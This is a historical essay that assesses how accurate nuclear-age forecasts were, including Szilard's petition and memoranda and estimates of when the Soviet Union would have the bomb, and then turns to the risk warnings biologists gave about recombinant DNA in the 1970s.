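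Szilard and 69 others signed this version. He thought the softer wording had gained little, since the total rose only from 59 to 70, but the job titles on the list suggest that it changed who signed. About 19 of the 70 worked in chemistry and the other 51 or so did not. If he was right that the chemists had stayed away in early July, around eight of the first signers did not sign again. But he misremembered some details, recalling 53 signatures on the first version and dating the second to the day before the Trinity test instead of the day after.

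Truman never saw the petition. Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed a related petition at the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, traced its route in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, Compton passed it to the army, and Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. An officer wrote the following year that forwarding it would have served "no useful purpose".

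### What the petition predicted

The final petition contains two claims that can be checked. One is that there is "almost no limit to the destructive power" of future bombs. It has no date and no measure, but on any sensible measure it was borne out. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, 2,500 times the 20 kilotons that Franck's committee had imagined. By the rule used earlier for blast damage, it could have destroyed

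3 × 2,500^(2/3) ≈ 550 square miles.

Its designers had planned for twice the yield. The limits on yield turned out to be practical. Huge bombs are hard to carry and waste much of their energy, and both sides later preferred smaller warheads. Five weeks before the petition, Szilard had signed the Franck Report, which gave much lower figures, so the petition's forecast held up partly because it gave no numbers.

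The petition also said that if rival powers held the bomb without any control, American and foreign cities would be "in continuous danger of sudden annihilation". That condition was met in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. No country has attacked a city with a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, but cities are in danger as long as somebody could destroy them at short notice. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had few bombs and few aircraft that could reach America. From the 1960s both sides kept missiles ready that could destroy most of the other's large cities within about half an hour. The claim was borne out, and the danger remains. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, told a meeting of American physicists that the number of nuclear weapons was increasing for the first time since the Cold War. The absence of attacks since Nagasaki is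 little evidence of how great the danger has been in any one year.

The first version of the petition had one more forecast, which Szilard cut from the famous final text. He wrote that once countries began to use atomic bombs in war, they would before long find it hard to resist annihilating cities with them. Governments have resisted for the 81 years since Nagasaki, so this forecast has not been borne out.

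The claim about America's moral position can't be scored. The petition said that if the United States violated its "obligation of restraint", it would lose standing "in the eyes of the world and in our own eyes", and would then find it harder to bring the bomb under control. Nobody measured that standing in July 1945, so later opinion can't be compared with it. Polls in August showed that Americans approved of the bombings, but people who approve of an act may later think worse of it. By 1960 David Lawrence, the editor of *U.S. News & World Report*, was asking the country to confess its guilt. Whether lost standing made it harder to bring the bomb under control depends on what would have happened without Hiroshima.

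It isn't clear that the United States broke the petition's condition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, including a promise that disarmed Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. The terms did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb. A defender of Truman could still argue that the president had done roughly what the petition asked, without having read it.

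The petition's 70 signers did not all share one forecast. When Szilard handed the petition over, he told Compton that some signers feared that using the bomb would start an arms race with Russia. Others, he said, thought that hiding the bomb would make other nations distrustful, and wanted an early demonstration.

### The chain reaction before fission

Szilard's other papers contain many more forecasts that can be checked. The forecasts in the table come from patents, letters and memoranda, except those on water and world government, which come only from his recollections.

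| Date | Szilard's claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Some element could sustain a chain reaction of neutrons | Uranium can | Borne out |
| 1934 | Beryllium might be that element | It can't sustain one | Not borne out |
| 1939 | Uranium in ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction | Natural uranium falls just short | Not borne out |
| 1939 | Uranium in graphite would sustain one | It did in Chicago in December 1942 | Borne out |
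| 1939 | A chain reaction is probably achievable "in the immediate future" | It took more than three years | Partly borne out |
| 1939 | Uranium bombs would probably be too heavy for aircraft | Aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima | Not borne out |
| 1945 | The Soviet Union might wait for an American explosion before starting industrial-scale work | Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima | Borne out |
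| 1945 | A rival starting now might have ten megatons of bombs within six years | The Soviet Union had about half a megaton | Not borne out |
| 1945 | Long-range rockets might carry atomic bombs | They did by the end of the 1950s | Borne out |
| 1945 | The world would end up under one government | It has not | Not borne out |
| 1947 | After six more months of worsening relations, events would probably be out of control | The Berlin crisis ended without war | Not borne out |

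The first of these is the most famous. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone expecting power from transmuting atoms was talking "the merest moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in London. While crossing a street, he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going by itself. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them. If each reaction triggers two more, the numbers double every round, and the eightieth round involves

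2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 atoms,

about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard knew what this might mean because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in 1956.

He didn't know of any such element. He suspected beryllium because, according to published figures, its nucleus was heavy enough to break up and release energy. The figures were wrong because they relied on a mismeasured mass for helium, one of the products. Physicists he approached in London were unenthusiastic, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to find him £2,000 for experiments.

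The patent Szilard filed in 1934 is also less prophetic than its reputation suggests. Wellerstein analyses its reactions on his blog, Restricted Data. In the main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single one and releases a double one. Each reaction leads to only one other, so the chain never grows. The process also needs a stable particle made of two neutrons, which does not exist. Szilard did suggest a branching reaction in beryllium, but it uses up energy. He came closer in an early draft, where he named uranium and thorium as elements that might work, but he wrongly took their ordinary radioactivity as the evidence for this. Wellerstein concludes that a physicist of 1934 could reasonably have dismissed Szilard as something of a crank. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so the idea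 was at least respectable.

Rutherford's forecast seems to have been the worse one, because he added that useful atomic power was not likely ever to come. But Szilard's colleagues had no evidence that the element he was looking for existed, and soon Szilard gave up too. After his last candidate, indium, failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium that same month. When Szilard heard the news in January, his five years of thinking about other elements had prepared him to see at once what uranium could do, and he cancelled his letter by telegram.

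### Secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt

Early in 1939 Szilard urged the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep quiet about neutrons from fission. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard and Fermi may have roughly agreed on the probability, but they disagreed about how to be cautious. Szilard thought caution meant assuming that the bomb would work.

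On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Szilard had already asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish anything similar, but Joliot's group published that month. Szilard still wanted the Americans to withhold their results. He predicted that Joliot would have to agree to do the same because he wouldn't see the American work. Columbia decided to publish, so Szilard's prediction was never tested.

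Szilard drafted the letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, that Albert Einstein signed. In an accompanying memorandum of 15 August, he wrote that if fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, it would be easy to build "extremely dangerous bombs". He was right in principle, but building one was not easy. He also expected the bombs to be carried by ship and exploded in port, because they would probably be too heavy for aircraft. The two used in 1945 weighed between four and five tons each, which a large bomber could carry. His most important omission was plutonium, a new element that a chain reaction in uranium produces and that can itself fuel a bomb. Neither he nor Fermi thought of this possibility until Louis Turner of Princeton pointed it out in May 1940.

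Katja Grace's 2015 case study asked whether Szilard had foreseen a danger and reduced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned her to look for lessons about advanced AI, and it lists her conclusions in *New report*. She credits him with predicting that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on one could have thousands of times the force of ordinary bombs, and that such weapons might prove critical in the conflict with Germany. The first two predictions were correct. She gives him too much credit for the third, since Germany surrendered before anyone had a bomb and had never come close to building one, although fear of a German bomb started the American effort.

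Szilard's actions achieved less than his predictions might suggest. Grace found that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and that it is unclear which he intended. Szilard later said he wanted secrecy, while Wellerstein thinks he was trying to get the British authorities' attention. His 1939 campaign worked better, and many physicists withheld sensitive results until Joliot published. Grace judges that the campaign probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because that project fell far behind for other reasons. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein calls the campaign Szilard's most important contribution to this story, because it led physicists to set up a system for reviewing papers before publication, which the Manhattan Project later absorbed.

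Grace found little sign that the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project, although that is the usual view and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats it. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000, and by Szilard's own account nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Wellerstein dates the turning point to 1941, when British scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush that a bomb was practical, and doubts that the timetable would have changed much if Einstein had never signed the letter. Szilard had correctly seen that a bomb might be possible, but the government acted mainly because other people persuaded it two years later.

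### The memorandum of March 1945

By the spring of 1945 Szilard was worried about Russia. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before it reached him, and in May he took it to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. In the memorandum Szilard objected to using the bomb much less strongly than he did in the petition, asking only whether the government should delay until it was better placed to negotiate a system of control.

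Szilard's numerical forecasts were mostly wrong. He thought that a country starting from scratch might, for about $500 million, have bombs equal to ten million tons of TNT within six years, and that a single attack might then destroy most major American cities. That is equal to 500 bombs of 20 kilotons each, but the Soviet Union had roughly 25 bombs in 1951. The danger he described did arrive, about ten years later than he forecast. He was counting on new methods of making bomb material from common uranium, much as Franck's committee counted on breeding.

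A reader in 1947 could not have noticed this. That year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed excerpts from a longer version of the memorandum beside Szilard's *To Stalin*, with the secret details removed. In the excerpts, Russia "may have accumulated enough" material for bombs after an unstated number of years. The editors presented the document as an example of clear thinking that had forecast the difficulties of the time, a claim that was hard to dispute without the missing figures.

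The longer version contains a better forecast than the Franck Report. Szilard wrote that if rockets made great progress after the war, it might become possible to drop atomic bombs on American cities "from very great distances". He sat on Franck's committee three months later, but its report left out the rocket forecast and kept his other idea, that enemies would smuggle bombs into the cities.

He also called preventive war the greatest danger of an arms race. Two years later, in an open letter titled *To Stalin*, Szilard asked the Soviet leader to broadcast to the American people every month. He warned that if the present trend lasted another six months, events would "more likely than not" escape the control of both governments, and that within perhaps a few years any general or admiral could start a war by blundering. The trend continued, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June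 1948, but the two governments kept control and negotiated an end to the blockade in May 1949.

### How his colleagues divided

In July 1945 Compton had Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, poll 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use it in the way that is militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
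| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
| Hold a public demonstration but do not use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it | 2% |

The result depends on what "a military demonstration in Japan" meant. It could mean dropping a bomb on a military target and then pausing, and the words "before full use" suggest that the demonstration was itself a partial use. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who forwarded the poll to Groves, read it that way. He added the first two options and later wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb against Japan. *U.S. News* added the second and third and reported in 1960 that 72% had wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, and both include the same 46%. Among the other respondents, 15% of the total wanted unrestricted use and 39% wanted no attack before a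 demonstration, or no attack at all. Gest calls Nichols's account inaccurate, and it was certainly convenient, but the question was ambiguous. One could even describe Hiroshima as the military demonstration, though Japan had only three days to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki.

Opinion at the other sites is harder to measure. Gest found 67 signatures on the Oak Ridge petition, which asked for the bomb to be demonstrated to the peoples of the world. He found about 152 on the three petitions in the government's file. These numbers understate the support because, according to the Nuclear Museum, military authorities stopped the circulation at Oak Ridge on security grounds. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition. The chemist Lilli Hornig, who worked there, thought the petition was a good idea but assumed that the military had already decided.

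Szilard remembered Oppenheimer saying, around the end of May, that the bomb would make "a very big bang" but was useless in war. Oppenheimer also hoped that the Russians would understand if the Americans told them beforehand. Szilard recalled replying that they would understand it "only too well."

The Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) admitted in its report of 16 June that fellow scientists were "not unanimous" about how to use the bomb. The panel also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised, although its report gave advice on all three.

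Szilard had written in March that only the small group of scientists working on the bomb could judge the situation the country would face in a few years. Yet he later credited the best foresight to someone outside that group, Joseph Weiner, a former government supply official. At a conference in Chicago that autumn, where the participants discussed preventive war and international inspection, Weiner said that neither would happen. He thought America would have the bomb to itself for some years, and that the bomb would subtly influence every diplomatic meeting. Then Russia would get one too, and a new equilibrium would follow. This was a remarkably good forecast of the next ten years, but the only record of it here is Szilard's recollection about fifteen years later, when he knew how things had turned out.

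## Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

Weiner did not predict when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb, but many other people did, in memos, testimony and magazine articles. They all answered roughly the same question within the same five years, while nobody in the West knew the answer, so their estimates allow the fairest comparison of forecasters that the bomb project offers.

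The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. It was a plutonium bomb of the same type that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The Americans detected the test by filtering radioactive dust from the air over the North Pacific, and on 23 September Truman announced it publicly, which Stalin had not done. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the test surprised everyone, even those who had predicted the date more or less correctly.

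### The dates they gave

The table counts each estimate from the month in which the forecaster gave it and compares the result with the date of the test.

| Made in | Forecaster | Time or date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant | 3 to 4 years | 1 to 2 years early |
| May 1945 | G. W. Read, DuPont | In effect, never | Wrong |
| June 1945 | Walter Carpenter, DuPont | At least 4 or 5 years, for a plutonium plant | Up to 9 months late, or more |
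| June 1945 | James Rafferty, Union Carbide | At least 10 years, for a gas-diffusion plant | At least 6 years late |
| September 1945 | General Groves | About 10 years | 6 years late |
| September 1945 | Experts advising Stimson | 4 to 20 years | 1 month to 16 years late |
| October 1945 | General Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years late |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | 6 years | 2 years late |
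| Autumn 1945 | Irving Langmuir | 2½ years | Over 1 year early |
| November 1945 | General Groves | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years late |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years | About 2 years late |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates (later part of the CIA) | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
| December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953 | Over 3 years late |
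| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least 4 years | Nearly 3 years late, or more |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely | Nearly 4 years late |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely | Nearly 4 years late |

Scientists' estimates from 1944 to 1946 were off by about two years at most. Gordin writes that even the physicists' low estimates were too long, but Bush, Conant and Langmuir all expected the bomb sooner than it came. Including the Franck Report's "three or four years", five estimates by scientists survive from this period, and their median is December 1948, eight months before the first Soviet test. Five is a small sample, but all were much closer than the range Groves gave in November 1945, whose midpoint was nearly fourteen years too late.

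By 1948 the scientists had lost this advantage. Compton told a reporter that the Soviet Union needed at least four more years to build a bomb, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it had none before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that April that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come". It had one sixteen months later, and at his 1954 security hearing Oppenheimer admitted that his estimate had been "a bad guess".

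Some forecasters had a stake in the answer. According to Gordin, the new Air Force, which would deliver America's atomic bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy favoured a later one, perhaps because it feared becoming obsolete. Bush and Conant also had a motive for giving a short estimate. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes how they included their estimate of three or four years in a proposal for sharing scientific information under an international body. Burr cites two historians who think they wrote the proposal to persuade senior officials that the American monopoly would not last.

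### Physics or factories

Most of the scientists began with the physics. As Gordin told the Carnegie Council in 2010, forecasters had only two cases to reason from. The United States had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany had failed to build one. Physicists who knew the work of Lev Landau or Igor Tamm saw no reason why Soviet scientists should be much slower than American ones. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. The physicists Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Seitz considered several countries' motives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and estimated five years.

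Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and thought its scientists were excellent. He told Congress that autumn that they might need two and a half years to build a bomb. By 1946, according to *Time*'s Science column, he had raised his estimate to three years, which correctly implied 1949.

Groves began by asking how long the Soviets would take to build a plutonium plant. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned Read, a senior official at DuPont, which had built the American plant at Hanford in Washington State. In a reply quoted by Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, Read said that DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, where the mechanics were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought that even with the full blueprints the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

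On 1 June four company executives gave the Interim Committee more measured opinions. Carpenter said that DuPont had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other firms. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that the Soviets could get precise enough equipment for a plant like his. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that captured Germans might help the Soviets start an electromagnetic pilot plant in nine months, but that a working plant would take at least three years. Rafferty estimated ten years for a gas-diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by forcing a gas through millions of very fine screens. The screens alone would take five of those years. According to the Department of Energy, the meeting confirmed the committee's view that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production plants.

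The executives' figures were better than the forecast Groves built on them. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Carpenter's figure was the relevant one. Rafferty's estimate of ten years was for a process this bomb didn't need. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium started up in June 1948, three years after Carpenter had said it would take at least four or five years.

In late November Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, more likely 20. When the chairman asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves said it was his guess, based on what the work had required in America. Hanford had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, at least half of them with special know-how, and American industry had taken over eighteen months to learn some of it. He added that his estimate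 might be too low and that it could take 40 to 50 years.

Groves also said he had no information that the Soviets were working with anything like American vigour, though Stalin had ordered his crash programme three months earlier. Groves thought a country could catch up in five to seven years if it had a great deal of open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The Soviet Union did it in less than four years, with only the help it could steal, seize or read in print.

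He had one good reason for his estimate that he couldn't give in public. An Anglo-American trust he had helped set up secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. A senator who heard only about subcontractors and machine tools couldn't judge how much the estimate depended on the supply of ore.

Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, meaning that he assumed the Soviets would do everything the American way. The scientists made a similar assumption when they based their estimates on the American timetable, but their estimates were more accurate, partly because the Soviet programme copied much of the American one.

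Groves had some grounds for distrusting physicists on industrial questions, as Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, shows by comparing early estimates of the bomb with the outcome. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, put the critical mass of uranium, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at 44 tons, or 13 with a shell to reflect neutrons back. Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235 in 1940 and thought a pound or two would do, which was tens of times too little. The MAUD report, which summarised British work in July 1941, settled on a 10 kg bomb with a yield of 3.6 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235, and yielded about 13 kilotons. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the forecast and the result were

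3.6 kt / 10 kg = 0.36 kt/kg,

13 kt / (64 kg × 0.8) ≈ 0.25 kt/kg.

This was a good forecast of a device that nobody would build for another four years, but the report's cost estimates were far too low. Its estimate for a plant making ten bombs a year was $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. Its estimate of the running cost was $1.4 million a bomb, but Ord calculates that the real figure was about $97 million, roughly 70 times as much. The heavier bomb explains only part of the gap, since the cost per kilogram of uranium-235 was still more than 13 times the estimate.

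Niels Bohr made the opposite error. He said in 1939 that nobody could build a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory, but at its peak the Manhattan Project took only 0.4% of the country's annual output. Ord is more impressed by the later planning, because the uranium and plutonium bombs were ready at almost the same time after three years of separate work. He attributes this partly to accurate scheduling and partly to coincidence. The managers could also spend more on whichever bomb was falling behind, which made their forecast much easier to meet.

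### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The CIA analysts who followed the Soviet programme were nuclear physicists and engineers in the Office of Reports and Estimates, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork". By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one.

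The main reason was an expected shortage of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union, the Anglo-American trust had bought up the ore elsewhere, and Western governments had restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts were confident that these measures were working. Soviet ore was poor, as they believed, often only 1 or 2% uranium, but Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

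In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts thought that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one that had started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. They reasoned that if the Soviets worked as fast from that point as the Americans had, they could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. The Americans had taken 957 days to get from the Chicago reactor to the Trinity test, and 957 days after 1 June 1947 is mid-January 1950.

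However, the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and 957 days after that is 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. American experience was thus an almost perfect guide to the Soviet timetable, though Steury argues that it was not a valid one, and such a close match must be partly luck. The analysts counted from a date five months too late, then treated the result as a worst case and moved their best guess to 1953.

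They also had evidence that Soviet uranium production was much larger than they believed. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and later that year shipping papers showed three rail cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German scientist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium. The amounts implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but discounted that possibility because the reactors would need more uranium than the Soviet Union was thought to have.

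Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris for the CIA's error. Steury suggests that analysts trained on hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources. They may also have had too little time for the subject, since none of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with the Soviet bomb. British intelligence used the same reasoning about uranium but came closer, forecasting January 1951. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953.

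### Spies, Germans and Stalin

None of the forecasters allowed explicitly for espionage, according to Gordin, so those who came close may have been lucky. Soviet agents had sent a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941 and news in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Gordin considers later information from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both at Los Alamos, crucial. They reported that plutonium would not work in a simple bomb that fires one piece of metal into another, and that explosives had to crush it inwards from all sides. The Soviet Union built its first bomb this way.

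Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. His estimate may be too high, because the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 and couldn't do much with a head start.

Gordin thinks the spies contributed less. The US government published the Smyth Report, its account of the American bomb project, on 12 August 1945, and Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely. The stolen papers reached only a few senior people and didn't show how big the factories had to be. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project for Stalin, feared a hoax and had separate laboratories check everything. Gordin believes the Soviets would probably have taken "not much longer" without the spies.

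If spying saved one to two years, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Bethe and Seitz's forecast of 1951 would then have been very nearly right. The shorter estimates, including the Franck Report's, would have been less accurate, so their accuracy was partly due to Fuchs's spying.

The Soviet Union took uranium as well as people from Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought the captured uranium had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That year can't simply be added to the one or two years saved by spying, since stolen knowledge of reactors saves no time while the builders are waiting for uranium. Most of the German scientists worked on a separate back-up project and, by Gordin's account, had almost no contact with the Soviet team. Riehl's uranium plant seems to have been the important exception.

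Gordin argues that Groves had listed the right obstacles, because shortages of uranium and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves wrongly assumed normal conditions. Stalin could take what the project needed from a hungry population, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip Eastern Europe of chemical plants.

Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos and did not need spies, took nearly six years to build a bomb, from the government's decision in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952. By that comparison, Bethe and Seitz's five years is a fair estimate of how long a poorer industrial country would need without a crash programme on Stalin's scale. They and the other physicists correctly judged that Soviet science was good enough, but they did not foresee how scarce uranium would be, or how far theft and coercion would make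 up for it.

### Did everyone fail?

Gordin concludes that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date. Secrecy meant that people with different information couldn't check one another's reasoning, and many came to estimate "five years" for unrelated and sometimes contradictory reasons. People who had said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. In July 1948, the CIA estimated mid-1953, which was also five years away.

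He also observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves did so in 1945, as did Compton and Oppenheimer in 1948. But Bush and Conant oversaw the wartime research and gave one of the shortest estimates, so access to secrets can't fully explain the differences.

Gordin points out that hardly any forecasters said what they meant by "having the bomb," which could be a first test, a stockpile, or a weapon able to reach America. The Soviet Union had only one bomb in August 1949 and exploded it in its first test. By 1951 it had roughly 25, so a forecast of 1951 was not late if it meant a small arsenal.

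His verdict fits the last two years before the test, when the leading scientists and the CIA were all wrong by years and their estimates were no longer improving as time passed. It is too harsh on the scientists of 1944 to 1946. Guesses ranged from two years to never, so some were bound to be nearly right, but these scientists' estimates were close together and fell on both sides of the actual date. A government that planned for 1951 would have been two years late, while one that believed Groves's testimony would have put off preparing until the 1960s.

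Truman's advisers combined these estimates, so he did not have to choose between them. In late September 1945 Robert Patterson, who was about to become secretary of war, told him in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. Patterson stressed the upper figure, telling Truman that the American monopoly would last no more than twenty years. The Soviet test came within about a month of the lower figure.

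## What biologists warned of in the 1970s and what they left out

Between 1971 and 1976, the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA named many hazards, but in their main statements they gave no probabilities and said almost nothing about timing. Most of what they wrote is therefore warning rather than forecast, and none of it is as easy to check as a predicted date for the first Soviet bomb.

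| Date | Statement | Hazards | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | Robert Pollack's phone call to Paul Berg | A gut bacterium carrying the genes of a tumour virus | No estimate | None |
| July 1973 | Letter from the Gordon Conference | New viruses with unpredictable effects on laboratory workers and the public | "Potentially hazardous" | "Eventually" |
| July 1974 | Letter asking for a moratorium | Antibiotic resistance or toxins in bacteria that lack them; more cancer from tumour-virus DNA | "Potential rather than demonstrated" | None |
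| June 1975 | Published Asilomar statement | The same, plus genes from dangerous microbes, viruses hidden in animal DNA, and ecological disruption | Four grades, from minimal to high | Mostly experiments that were already possible |
| June 1976 | Federal guidelines | The same, plus worse plant diseases and the release of engineered organisms | "Conjectural and speculative" | Review at least once a year |

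### From one experiment to a moratorium

Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would copy itself inside *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that many molecular biologists worked with. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object.

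Fredrickson (1991), the official who issued the 1976 guidelines, reports in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Pollack said it would be "a real disaster" if one of the viruses then in use turned out to cause cancer in people. The evidence on that point was fairly reassuring. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar to review what they knew of tumour viruses, including SV40, which had contaminated early polio vaccine. Data on several million vaccinated people showed no change in the rate or type of cancer, though the scientists recognised that they would eventually need a fuller study.

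By then Berg had put off the worrying part of his experiment. In the autumn of 1971 he told his co-workers that they should not yet put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Pollack also drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* with a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, but they never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut by this enzyme will join, whatever species they come from. Combining DNA had been laborious in Berg's laboratory, but the enzyme made it easy for almost anyone. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that new kinds of viruses "with biological activity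 of unpredictable nature may eventually be created", and asked only for a committee to study the problem.

Berg chaired the committee, which first met in April 1974. Norton Zinder, one of its members, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), proposed the moratorium and asked researchers to think carefully before joining any animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. This cast some suspicion on almost all work with animal genes. But the signatories exempted combinations of resistance genes that plasmids already carry in nature, using nature as their standard of safety.

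### Why a dangerous gut bacterium seemed possible

An engineered bacterium could harm the public only if several things happened. It had to get into someone, usually a laboratory worker who swallowed it. It then had to settle in the gut or pass its plasmid to bacteria already living there. The foreign gene had to work in the bacteria that carried it, and those bacteria had to spread to other people.

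Antibiotic resistance was the easier case to imagine. Bacteria pass plasmids to one another, and *E. coli* can exchange genes with species that cause disease, so a resistance gene might move from a harmless laboratory strain to a dangerous one. If a patient then took the antibiotic, it would kill the competing bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The cancer scenario depended on less likely events. A bacterium with tumour-virus genes would copy them every time it divided, and some of that DNA might enter its host's cells and cause tumours, as the virus does. Nobody knew whether bacterial DNA could infect human cells in this way.

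Biologists could disagree modestly about each step and enormously about the result. Suppose that one of them gives each of the four steps a 1 in 10 chance, another gives each a 1 in 100 chance, and the steps are independent:

(1/10)⁴ = 1 in 10,000,

(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100,000,000.

They differ by a factor of 10 at each step and by a factor of 10,000 overall.

Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, thought that the new organisms would not spread. He wrote to Berg in September 1974 that bacteria recombine DNA all the time in nature, including in the human gut, and that a new combination spreads only if it competes well with other organisms. If the laboratory's combinations competed well, he argued, they would already be widespread, so only the laboratory workers were at risk. This account of his argument comes from Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which draws on Sheldon Krimsky's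 history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). The virologist Renato Dulbecco agreed that laboratory *E. coli* would soon disappear from the gut, and bacteria carrying an extra plasmid even sooner.

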